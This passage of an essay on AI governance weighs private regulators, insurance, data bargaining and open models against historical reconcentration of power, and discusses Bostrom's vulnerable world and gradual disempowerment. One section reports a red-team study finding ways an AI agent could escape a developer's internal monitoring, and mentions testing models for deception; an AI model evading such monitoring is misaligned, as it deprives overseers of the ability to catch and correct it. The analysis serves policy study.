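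Competition law is an obstacle here, as it is to a joint pause by developers. American law lets employees bargain together through a union, but independent writers who agree on a price may be running an illegal cartel. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities for a "safe harbor", a promise not to treat such groups as cartels. The case for an exemption is stronger for writers than for AI companies, because writers start with so little power. But a group could still harm its customers by charging very high prices, which small developers would find harder to pay than OpenAI would.

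The group's power also depends on how hard its data is to replace. Developers can instead use older text, data from non-members, or AI-generated text. Bargaining may therefore work best for people who keep producing new information that nobody else has, such as scientists and local reporters.

### Open models and open protocols

Open-weight models give customers and researchers an alternative to closed ones, but the developer still decides whether to release the next open model. Vincent and colleagues doubt that open models will spread power far enough, because the best closed models may remain more capable and because people need money to run or profit from an open one.

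An open protocol is a public set of rules that lets different companies' products work together, as the protocols behind email do. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol for connecting AI models to tools and databases. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A business that connects its records through the protocol can switch to another company's model without rebuilding the connections, so it can more easily leave a developer that raises prices or becomes careless. Whoever maintains the protocol can still change its rules.

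Neither kind of openness rewards safety by itself. Customers who can switch easily may choose a cheaper or less restricted model just as readily as a safer one.

### Who still decides

| Design | Who makes the main decision | New power compared with doing nothing | Who can check it | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Officials who set outcomes and grant licences | Large, because every developer needs a regulator's approval | Courts and the legislature | By revoking licences, if enough regulators remain |
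| Voluntary verification | Officials who set the criteria for verifiers | Small, unless approval protects developers from lawsuits | Courts | Easily |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators who set liability and minimum cover | Moderate, because insurers can refuse a developer | Courts and rival insurers | By repeal |
| Compute permits | Whoever sets the total | Very large | Courts and the legislature | By changing the total |
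| Data bargaining | The group's negotiators | Moderate, if the data is hard to replace | Members and competition authorities | Members can leave, but trained models keep what they learned |
| Open-weight models | The developer, until release | Small for the developer, but every user gains some | Nobody, after release | No |

### The search for a lenient regulator

The main objection to private regulators is that developers will choose the most lenient one. Suppose a strict regulator charges $2 million and usually finds a flaw that delays a model by a month, which costs the developer $50 million. A lenient regulator could charge $10 million, find nothing and still save the developer $42 million. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 could start such a "race to the bottom". Hadfield and Clark also warn of this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008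 financial crisis.

California's ban on payment by results only partly addresses the objection, because a verifier that approves everyone can still expect more business next year, even if that isn't written into any contract.

Hadfield and Clark rely mainly on the threat of losing a licence. If leniency earns a regulator an extra $G$, its licence is worth $L$, and the government catches it with probability $q$, the threat works when

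$$qL > G.$$

If a lenient regulator earns an extra $8 million but risks losing a licence worth $40 million, the government must catch more than one in five such regulators to make leniency unprofitable. Competitors might help by reporting a lenient rival that was taking their customers. Hadfield and Clark also suggest limiting each regulator's share of the market, which would keep other regulators in business and make it easier to close a bad one.

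Catching a lenient regulator is easiest when failures are common. A government can compare the accident rates of cars that different regulators supervise, but catastrophes are too rare for this kind of comparison. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 under a strict regulator and 1 in 100 under a lenient one. The strict regulator has a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and the lenient one has a 90 percent chance, so their records would probably look identical.

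Officials would need another way to compare private regulators. They could plant flaws in a test model and see which regulators found them. Hadfield and Clark suggest a similar check for drones, in which governments try to break into drones that a private regulator has approved. But such tests would require some of the technical expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply.

Another answer is to stop developers from choosing their own regulators. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this idea in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund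 and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers made all these changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI evaluators, with funding from the government or a shared pool so that they don't depend on any one developer. Random assignment would go further, because a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. It would also remove developers' freedom to switch evaluators, which was meant to make private regulators efficient. The government would control the assignments, although a lottery would stop officials from sending a friendly evaluator to a company they favoured.

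## Whether decentralised systems hand power to intermediaries

A market that spreads decisions among many people still needs intermediaries to check quality, pool small stakes or connect strangers. An intermediary may be an auditor, an investment fund, a hosting service or the software through which people use a network. If most people come to rely on the same few intermediaries, those few can gain the power the system was supposed to spread. This is called reconcentration, and it has happened in shareholding, fishing, finance and several computer networks designed to have no centre.

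### Why power gathers again

Suppose 1,000 investors want to know whether a company will repay its debts. If each spends $10,000 finding out, they spend $10 million in total. An agency could do the work once for $50,000 and sell the answer to each of them for $100. The work costs the same however many people buy the answer, so the agency with the most customers can charge the least, an advantage economists call an economy of scale.

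The investors also have trouble judging the agency's work, since they hired it to avoid doing that work themselves. Their safest choice is usually an agency that other people already trust. A new agency has no record, so it struggles to win the customers it needs to build one.

Network effects strengthen the leaders further. A marketplace is more useful to buyers if it has more sellers, and vice versa, so both tend to join marketplaces that are already large.

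Delegation can concentrate power even when it saves nobody money. Suppose an association has 10,000 members with one vote each. Most are busy, so 7,000 ignore its decisions and 450 vote for themselves. The other 2,550 give their votes to three delegates, who end up with 900, 850 and 800. A motion needs 1,501 of the 3,000 votes cast. Any two delegates can pass one, but a single delegate can't, even with all 450 independent voters. On the Banzhaf index of voting power, each delegate has a third of the power and everyone else has none. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration is 1 for the votes that members own and about 2,410 for the votes cast.

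Two delegates can therefore run the association with the votes of 17.5 percent of its members. But they would lose if everyone else who votes opposed them and 501 of the 7,000 absent members joined the opposition. The members who delegated could also take their votes back. The delegates' real power depends on how easily members can monitor and replace them.

### Czech vouchers and the funds that collected them

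After the fall of communism, Czechoslovakia tried to turn its citizens into shareholders. Every adult could buy a book of vouchers for about $35 and use them to bid for shares in state-owned businesses (McGraw Hill, *Voucher privatization in Czechoslovakia*). Each book held 1,000 points, which people could not exchange for cash. More than 80 percent of Czech adults eventually took part (Fitzsimmons, 2002, *Investment Privatization Funds, Banks and Corporate Governance in the Czech Republic*).

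Few people were interested at first. *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, a lecture from February 1992, reports that fewer than a million had registered by the end of 1991. Then a new company, Harvard Capital and Consulting, offered to collect people's vouchers, invest them and buy back the resulting shares at a guaranteed price. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, had studied at Harvard, but the company had no connection with the university. He promised a return of 1,000 percent, and more than 800,000 Czechs gave him their vouchers (IR Impact, *Governance Czech-Up*, 1996). Other funds made similar offers, and registrations rose sharply.

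*Institutional Investors in the Czech Voucher Privatisation* (Šuterová, 2020) reports that 429 funds competed for vouchers in the first wave of privatisation, in 1992, and received 72 percent of them. One management company could run several funds, and the ten largest management companies controlled 67 percent of the funds' vouchers, or about 48 percent of all vouchers. In the second wave, in 1994, funds received 63.5 percent of vouchers, and the ten largest management companies controlled about a third of all vouchers.

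Banks or an insurer sponsored all of the five largest funds in the first wave except Harvard. The state still owned the banks, as Transitions Online pointed out, so some of the power over supposedly private companies had returned to the government through the funds.

The citizens owned the funds, but the sponsor usually owned the company that managed them, according to Anderson's *Voucher funds in transitional economies* (1994). The managers had little reason to improve the businesses, because a fund could hold no more than 20 percent of any company and its manager could charge only 2 percent of the fund's value a year. If a manager rescued a failing factory and raised its value by 100 million crowns, the fund would gain at most 20 million, and the manager's fee would rise by at most 400,000 a year. If the manager instead persuaded the factory to sell a building worth 10 million to the manager's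 own firm for 1 million, a kind of theft Czechs called tunnelling, the firm would gain 9 million at once.

In 1996 IR Impact, a magazine about investor relations, still called Harvard a leader in corporate governance because it challenged company managers more than the banks did. Kožený had meanwhile diverted money from the Harvard funds to shell companies in Cyprus, according to Milbank (2014), a law firm that worked on a later case. He moved to the Bahamas, which refused to extradite him. In 2010 a Czech court sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay about $410 million to the fund and its 250,000 shareholders. The Supreme Court later upheld the sentence, and Radio Prague International's *Supreme Court confirms jail sentence for Viktor Kožený* puts the damage at 16 billion crowns. The sale of his house in Aspen might return about half a billion crowns (Radio Prague International's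 *Czech shareholders ripped off by Kožený could gain from sale*), or about 3 percent of the damage.

Šuterová argues that such looting was the exception. She compared the share prices of 149 funds with the Prague stock market from 1993 to 1999 and found that most funds moved with the market, as an honestly managed portfolio of Czech shares would. The funds' prices also became steadier and their discounts smaller around 1998, when parliament tightened the rules.

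The test can detect theft from a fund much better than theft from the companies the funds partly owned, because those companies made up the market index. If managers looted them, the index would fall along with the funds, and the comparison would show nothing wrong. A substantial minority of the funds, 27 of 149, were also involved in fraud. Still, the study is good evidence against the popular belief that all the funds were crooked.

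Without the funds, power might have gone to company managers instead, since shareholders with tiny stakes could hardly have supervised them. In Russia, where funds collected only 23 percent of the vouchers, managers received far more of the shares than Czech managers did. Larger owners did not guarantee better management either. Kočenda (2003) found no link between concentrated ownership and improved performance in Czech companies from 1996 to 1999.

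### Iceland's fishing quotas

Iceland's fishing quotas resemble the tradable permits that a government might use to limit computing power. The government sets a total catch, and companies can buy and sell shares of it. In 1991, when this system covered all the main species, the ten largest companies held 24 percent of the quota. The ten largest now hold 57.7 percent, and the twenty largest hold 76.8 percent, according to Matís' *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry*.

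As economists expected, trading led efficient companies to buy out less efficient ones. Modern ships and processing plants cost more than small companies could afford. *Icelandic fisheries*, a 2006 study, concludes that the national economy gained, although the changes also caused serious economic hardship. Owners of large vessels generally supported the system, while most owners of small boats opposed it.

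The law caps each company's share at 12 percent to keep a few companies from acquiring everything. No company was above the cap in January 2023, when the largest, Brim, had 11.34 percent (Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023)). For the 2025–26 season, Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* lists 377 companies with quota and puts Brim's share at 9.16 percent. The shares of the five largest companies imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at most about 530, which looks very competitive.

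But the HHI is calculated as if the companies were independent, and many of them own parts of one another. Under the law, if one company owns less than half of another, the second company's quota doesn't count toward the first one's cap. A company with 12 percent of the quota could buy 49 percent of three others the same size. It would then strongly influence 48 percent of the national catch without breaking the rule. Matís describes clusters of connected companies whose links outsiders can't fully see. In 2025 the fisheries ministry proposed counting the quotas together whenever one company owned at least 20 percent of another. The bill met heavy criticism and has not advanced.

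But the quota holders have not captured the whole state. In 2025, after 160 hours of debate, parliament passed a new law on fishing fees over the industry's objections (WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*).

### Credit ratings and company audits

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Three agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, issue most ratings. The figures in the table come from reports by the EU, British and American financial markets regulators: ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024), the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*, and an SEC staff report (2025).

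| Market and measure | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, revenue in 2023 (ESMA) | 47.8% | 30.6% | 11.9% | 90.3% |
| UK, revenue in 2024 (FCA) | 34.9% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 91.6% |
| US, ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 (SEC) | 50.0% | 31.7% | 12.5% | 94.2% |

Regulators helped create this market. In 1975 the SEC began using credit ratings to decide how much capital brokers needed, and it recognised only these three agencies, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. Large investors still reinforce the agencies' position. CalPERS, the biggest American public pension fund, accepts only the same three for several of its investment programmes, according to Open Banker.

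The borrower usually pays for its own rating, so an agency that is too strict may lose business. By early 2007, ratings of complex securities, many of them built from mortgages, brought in 53 percent of Moody's revenue (Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*). Many of these securities soon proved far riskier than their ratings implied. Yet even after the 2008 crisis, the three agencies' share of American ratings fell only from 98.8 percent in 2007 to 94.2 percent in 2023.

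More competition might not make the ratings better, because having more agencies to choose from makes it easier to find a lenient one, as it does with private AI regulators. Small and medium-sized agencies issue more than 80 percent of the private ratings that American insurers use, according to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025). A study by the association of state insurance regulators found that smaller agencies' private ratings were notably higher on average than those of the association's own office. A press report on the study, included in a response published by ESMA, also quotes Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, attacking the research as unsound. Separately, SEC staff found that a small agency's targets encouraged analysts to work as fast as possible without regard to quality.

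The market for company audits is about as concentrated. Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audited 97 percent of Britain's 350 largest listed companies when the Competition and Markets Authority examined the market in 2018, and they still audit almost every company in America's S&P 500 index. A fifth firm, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. With only four left, a regulator has good reason to hesitate before closing one, however badly it behaves. The threat of losing a licence is supposed to discipline private regulators, but it weakens as their market becomes more concentrated.

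### Bitcoin and Ethereum

Cryptocurrencies are a hard test for the idea of reconcentration because their designers set out to avoid relying on any central body. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518, 2023) still gives a reason to expect reconcentration, arguing that decentralising a function often just moves control elsewhere, such as to the people who write the software. He defines centralisation as a state in which one entity or a small group can exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from a function of the internet. The document appeared in the main series of internet standards papers, but it gives his own view and is not a standard.

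Bitcoin pays people called miners to record transactions. About every ten minutes, one miner wins the right to add a block of transactions and collects a reward. A miner with a millionth of the network's computing power would win about once in 19 years. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their chances and pay them small, steady amounts. The pool's operator usually chooses which transactions go into the block. In early 2025, six pools produced more than 95 percent of blocks, according to *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, an analysis by the developer 0xB10C. The largest, Foundry, had about 30 percent.

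But the pools don't own most of the machines, and miners can leave within minutes. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.io briefly passed 50 percent, enough to reverse recent payments. Miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40 percent.

On Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, the people who approve blocks put up a deposit that they can lose if they cheat. They can earn more by arranging transactions cleverly, which favours large participants with expert staff. To help small participants keep up, developers split the work, and specialists called builders now assemble most blocks and bid to have them approved. Even a novice can therefore sell an expert the right to fill a block. *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2024), by Sen Yang, Kartik Nayak and Fan Zhang, reports that two builders were producing more than 85 percent of blocks. Splitting the work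 to help small participants had concentrated power in the builders, much as Nottingham warns.

Governments can pressure intermediaries like these. In August 2022 the American government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that hid the origin of payments. Some relays, the services that pass Ethereum blocks from builders to approvers, screened out Tornado Cash transactions, and by that November they were handling almost four-fifths of new blocks. Some approvers did not use those relays, so Tornado Cash payments took longer but could still go through.

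Pooling also concentrated the deposits. Lido, a service that combines small investors' deposits, held about 32 percent of all deposited ether in 2023, close to the third that would let a single actor stop the network from finalising transactions. Lido divides the deposits among dozens of separate operators, which reduces this danger. Its token holders voted overwhelmingly in 2022 against limiting its growth, but by 2025 its share had fallen to about a quarter as investors chose competitors.

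Lido's token holders form a decentralised autonomous organisation, in which people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions, studied ten large organisations of this kind in 2022 and found that fewer than 1 percent of holders typically had 90 percent of the votes. Robin Fritsch, Marino Müller and Roger Wattenhofer studied three in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) and also found that a few addresses controlled most votes, but those addresses rarely changed a result that smaller voters wanted. Large holders may share the smaller voters' interests, or people may avoid proposing anything that large holders would reject, and counting votes can't show which explanation is right.

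### Email and Mastodon

Anyone can run an email server and exchange messages with every other server. Nottingham explains that most people let someone else do it because the fight against spam has made a server hard to maintain. A large provider can also mistake a small server's messages for spam and cut that server's users off from many of the people they want to reach, and the small server's owner has little recourse.

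In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring anyone who sent their users more than about 5,000 emails a day to prove the sender's identity, make unsubscribing easy and keep spam complaints low. The rules were sensible and probably reduced spam, but two companies had effectively set them for businesses everywhere without needing the agreement of any standards body or legislature.

A common protocol also can't force companies to cooperate. Nottingham's example is XMPP, a chat standard that lets users of different services talk to each other. Many of the largest services that adopted it didn't let their customers talk to people on other services, which locked those customers in.

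Mastodon is a social network made up of thousands of independent servers. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (2019), by Aravindh Raman and colleagues, found that three hosting networks carried about 62 percent of its users. Amazon alone carried more than 30 percent, although only 6 percent of the servers used it. Mastodon has changed a great deal since then, so these figures are out of date, but they illustrate a mistake that is still easy to make, which is to judge how decentralised a network is by counting its servers and overlook that far fewer companies host them.

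### When dispersal lasts

Some systems have kept power dispersed for centuries, including several that the political economist Elinor Ostrom described in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred people from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, which tied each family's share to its own farm. Icelandic fishing quotas, by contrast, are easy to buy and accumulate.

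In *When Decentralization Fails* (Cosmos Institute, 2026), Chalmers builds on Ostrom's work and criticises proposals to hand AI to the communities it affects. Chalmers asks who would belong to such a community, and expects activists and professionals to dominate its meetings because they are the ones who turn up. A network of community-owned models would also need computers, technical standards and a way to settle disputes. Whoever provided these would gain power over the communities.

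On Chalmers's reading, the commons that lasted were governed by people who used the resource and bore the consequences of their own rules. They noticed violations in the course of their ordinary work, so monitoring took little extra effort. They also had more than one way to enforce the rules, so one failure did not ruin the system. Some commons had a higher authority for disputes that local groups could not settle. In Valencia, farmers' associations divide the water within each canal, and a water court has met every Thursday outside the cathedral for at least five centuries to settle conflicts.

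Chalmers wants many overlapping intermediaries for AI. A medical licensing body could refuse to approve doctors who relied on unsafe tools, a malpractice insurer could charge them more, and a hospital could decline to buy the tools. An AI company would have to satisfy all of these bodies, so capturing one regulator would not be enough. Unlike the Czech funds and the rating agencies, each body would have authority over only one part of life, and the bodies would answer to different people.

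The proposal has two weaknesses. One reader commented that fishermen want both to catch fish and to have fish left next year, whereas taxi drivers judging self-driving cars might call them unsafe just to protect their jobs. Chalmers also accepts that a handful of companies would still make the strongest models, however many professional bodies there were. If every hospital rejected a model, its developer could still use it internally or sell it to an army.

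Even a powerful intermediary is usually easier to leave than a state or a monopoly. A miner can change pools in minutes, while leaving a government may mean emigrating. Nottingham lists efficiency, simplicity, specialised skill and sometimes better privacy among the benefits of intermediaries, and notes that the public can watch one central body more easily than hundreds of small ones. Reconcentration is therefore a reason to examine an intermediary's power, but it doesn't prove that people would be better off without the intermediary.

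### The few people who can test a frontier model

Only a few organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute, can test the most capable models for dangers such as deception or help with biological weapons. The work needs expensive computing and rare skills, and the best-known evaluators attract the skilled staff and the invitations to test models. The same forces favoured the large credit rating agencies.

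Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, even when they don't charge them. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. A rating agency that offends a borrower loses a fee but can still read the company's published accounts, whereas an evaluator that loses access to an unreleased model can't test it at all. A government institute has the same problem if the developer's cooperation is voluntary. Paying evaluators from an independent fund, as Anthropic has suggested, would therefore leave much of their dependence in place.

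A case at OpenAI in October 2026 shows what access can achieve and how fragile it may be. Two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways an agent could have escaped notice. When the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but it now monitors all such training for its most capable models. Outsiders could not have found these gaps without the company's help.

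On 9 October, about two weeks before METR published the report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute the company's account.

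The public evidence does not show who is right, but the effect on evaluation may be similar either way. Outside evaluators rely on employees to tell them which systems matter and where the weak points are. Employees who think they could be fired for a careless message to an evaluator will say less, even if the company has formally granted access, and embedded evaluators would face this problem every day.

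If a law or an insurer required an evaluator's approval, having several evaluators to choose from might add little protection. They might all use similar tests, and a developer that learned to pass one could probably pass the others.

### What lies beneath open models

Several companies could make an open-weight model harder to use, even though anyone can copy it and no equivalent of a rating agency has to approve its use. Most people download such models from one website, Hugging Face, and many then run them on computers rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, using Nvidia's chips. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. People who already had the file could still keep and share it, so the block slowed the model's spread but didn't stop it.

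These companies have more power the further down the supply chain they are. A website that hosts files is fairly easy to replace, and a customer can move an open model to a different cloud. Replacing Nvidia's chips takes much longer, and ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines have no substitute. Open weights remove the developer's control over a model, but they have little effect on the companies below the developer in the chain.

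Vincent and colleagues, who doubt that open models will spread power far enough, want writers and researchers to bargain over their data through intermediaries. But these intermediaries could reconcentrate power too, because an AI company would rather sign one contract with a large group than a hundred with small ones. Members would then need a way to leave without losing the benefit of the contract.

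### Remedies that have worked, and some that have not

Interoperability, which lets different companies' products work together, makes it possible to leave an intermediary but doesn't make it easy. Someone with a gmail.com address can email people who use any provider, but loses the address by leaving Google. People who own their domain name can keep their address when they switch providers. Mastodon users can take their followers to a new server but not their old posts.

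A legal right to switch can help more. In 1993 American regulators let businesses keep their toll-free telephone numbers when they changed companies. The economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI then cut their prices for toll-free service, which suggests that customers had been staying because they feared losing their numbers. For AI, a similar right might let a business take its stored conversations, settings and fine-tuning data to a competing developer. But the right is useful only if there is another supplier to switch to, so it would do little for a company that needs the most advanced chips.

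Limits on market share have a poorer record. Iceland's cap failed to stop clusters of connected companies from forming. The Czech limit of 20 percent restrained each fund, but it also meant that a fund kept only a fifth of the gains when it improved a business. Under a gentler EU rule, borrowers who hire two or more rating agencies should consider one with less than 10 percent of the market, and record the decision if they choose only larger ones. The three leading agencies' combined share fell from 90.34 to 90.26 percent in the latest year that ESMA compares. *'Big Three' credit rating firms maintain iron grip in Europe* (Jones, 2023) reports that their share had fallen only slightly despite years of such efforts.

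A cap on AI permits or evaluators would need to count together all firms under common control or influence, so regulators would have to know who owns each firm. It would also have to leave room for specialists. A.M. Best issues less than half of 1 percent of all American credit ratings but a third of those for insurance companies, more than any of its larger rivals. An evaluator that tested only for biological risks might be equally valuable, and a strict cap could penalise it for doing that work well.

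Separating roles works best when it removes a conflict of interest. After Enron, Congress stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, so the auditors had less to lose by reporting bad news. Ethereum's separation of builders from approvers had a different purpose and created a new bottleneck. Nottingham suggests two useful limits on any intermediary. It should come between people only if at least one of them has chosen to use it, and it should see and control no more than its job requires. Encryption applied the second limit to the web. Companies that carry web traffic could once read and alter every page, but now they mostly see only where the traffic is going.

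An AI evaluator can't work under quite the same limit, because its job requires it to see a great deal. Its control can still be narrow. One body could choose the evaluator, another could do the testing, and a public agency could decide what to do about the results. The evaluator would also need a legal right of access that the developer could not withdraw, and employees would need protection when answering its questions. That would give the state more power over developers, because officials would have to enforce the right. The alternative is to let each company decide who may inspect it.

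## Whether concentration of power is the right standard

A legal right for evaluators to enter AI companies would increase the state's power, but it might also prevent a catastrophe. Anyone who judged remedies only by how much power they concentrate would overlook that benefit. Supporters of that standard mainly fear that AI could make power permanent. Critics reply that spreading power can be dangerous too, that who can take power away may matter more than how concentrated it is, and that people could lose power without any person gaining it.

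### When more actors mean more danger

Suppose each of $n$ AI developers has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is 4.9 percent for five developers and 63 percent for 100. A policy that gave many more people the strongest AI would leave each of them with less power over the others, but it could make disaster much more likely.

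Independence means that one developer's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. This is probably not quite true, because AI companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. If all five developers either failed together or not at all, the total would stay at 1 percent.

The calculation also assumes that each developer's risk stays the same however many there are. A developer with no competitors might take more care because it had no race to win, or it might hide its mistakes because nobody else could check its claims. Merging five developers into one lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if the merged project's chance of causing one is below 4.9 percent. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the only developer could itself be dangerous, because companies and governments that feared losing everything would take bigger risks.

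The best reply to this objection is that power can spread without spreading the ability to cause a catastrophe. Suppose three bodies each mistake a dangerous model for a safe one 10 percent of the time, again independently. If any of them can release the model alone, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will. If all three have to agree, the chance of release is 0.1 percent. Both arrangements divide power among three bodies, but adding bodies that can release a model alone increases the danger, while adding bodies that can block a release reduces it. However, if each body also rejects 10 percent of safe models by mistake, requiring all three to agree will block 27 percent of them.

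### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Bostrom thinks we were lucky that they do.

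Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. If technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nobody can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) is like this and that no threat would deter them.

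Bostrom argues that general protection would require policing good enough to stop attacks before they happen, and global governance strong enough to stop states from attacking or racing each other. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor. He estimates that the whole system would cost less than 1 percent of world output if the tags cost about $140 per person a year.

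He considers the hypothesis an open question and does not conclude that governments should build this system. He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger control that other reasons might outweigh. A world government would be a single point of failure, and even an unused surveillance system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". But he doubts that people could safely wait until the danger was obvious, because the system would take years to build and warning might come only days ahead. To limit abuse, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve its use, like the three bodies that must all agree to release a model.

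Critics attack different steps of the argument. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe, though a few would be enough if the weapon were sufficiently powerful and easy to make. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the number isn't fixed, because repression can radicalise people, so a surveillance state might create some of the attackers it was trying to catch. His main example is a character in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution, so he describes a plausible mechanism without showing how common it is.

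Ćirković would instead map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. But the map might help people who want to build them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to start what are now leading AI companies.

The forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* doubts that a government with total surveillance would use it to protect people, since the government could stay rich and powerful without doing so. It favours defences such as vaccines and protective equipment. Commenters replied that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends, and that a technology these defences could defeat would by definition not be a black ball. Their reply keeps Bostrom's argument valid but leaves open whether any black ball exists. Nielsen points out that the answer depends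 on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity, so better defences could make a vulnerable world safer.

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would protect humanity. They fear that emergency measures taken in its name would serve "a global security elite" and preserve existing inequalities between countries.

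Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports only a central authority that can reliably prevent a few acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as releasing a plague. That could justify keeping a model that can design a plague away from the public, but not letting the same officials decide who may sell a chatbot. In practice the two powers are hard to separate, because the same general-purpose model can be used to design a plague and to run a chatbot.

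### Whether anyone can take the power away

A weaker body could do more harm than a stronger one if its members are harder to remove. For example, a licensing agency might be able to block any AI model, but have a head whom the legislature can dismiss. Another board might only set the fees for safety tests, but have members whom nobody can dismiss. If the agency fell into bad hands, it might do 10 units of harm a month for the six months it took to replace its head, or 60 units in total. A bad fee board might do only one unit a month, but it would reach the same total after five years and then continue.

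*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar test to humanity as a whole. People who lose their influence are permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way to regain it.

This objection is strong against anyone who measures only market shares or votes. It is weaker against a standard that also considers whether others can check or replace the people in power. But the amount of power still matters under that standard, because a body with enough of it can weaken the checks on it. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, classified the fallout measurements that might have contradicted it. Some harm also happens too fast for a dismissal to help. An official who used an unreleased model to stage a coup might need only a few days.

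In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) treats centralisation as one of five choices. The others are how strictly to enforce rules, how easily to change them, whether companies or the wider public should lead, and how many kinds of harm to cover. Two equally powerful agencies could differ on all four. Schiff also notes that centralisation can make it simpler to take part, presumably because a small campaign group can follow one body more easily than twenty. However, decentralised institutions may be harder to capture and may cope better when one of them fails.

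### Losing power to no one

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without anybody seizing it. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to work, create and govern. Each time a company or ministry replaces staff with AI, it needs people a little less. Nobody has to plan this, because an organisation that refuses may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

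Suppose 1,000 companies of equal size share a market, and people run all of them. The HHI is 10, which is extremely low. Now suppose every company hands its decisions to AI systems because the companies that do so make more money. The index is still 10, but people no longer decide what any of the companies do.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes how competition could cause this even where people keep their jobs. Teams of people and AI may produce work that reflects human values less well than people would alone, but they will still win business if they are faster or more capable.

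Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one part of society would correct another, because the same change would weaken people's influence over every part. A government that depended on AI companies for revenue would have less reason to restrain them, and AI-generated news and entertainment might make voters less likely to demand that it do so.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this account too mechanical. The account includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society moves towards catastrophe with little opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and countries to take different paths, perhaps well before AI can do most jobs. This is a good criticism of the early part of the account, when people can still withhold their labour. It is less reassuring about the later part, because people who fail to resist early may have little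 left to bargain with.

A standard based only on who gains power would miss gradual disempowerment. Including who loses power could fix this. A law that required human approval for important decisions would then be judged more favourably because it would help people keep power, even though officials would need new authority to enforce it.

### Comparing unlike powers

Stead and Hobbs distinguish political, economic, military and epistemic power, but there is no way to convert amounts of one into amounts of another. Nobody can say how many shares in OpenAI equal the right to block a model, or how many drones equal control of the news. Adding an index of votes to an index of market shares would produce a meaningless number.

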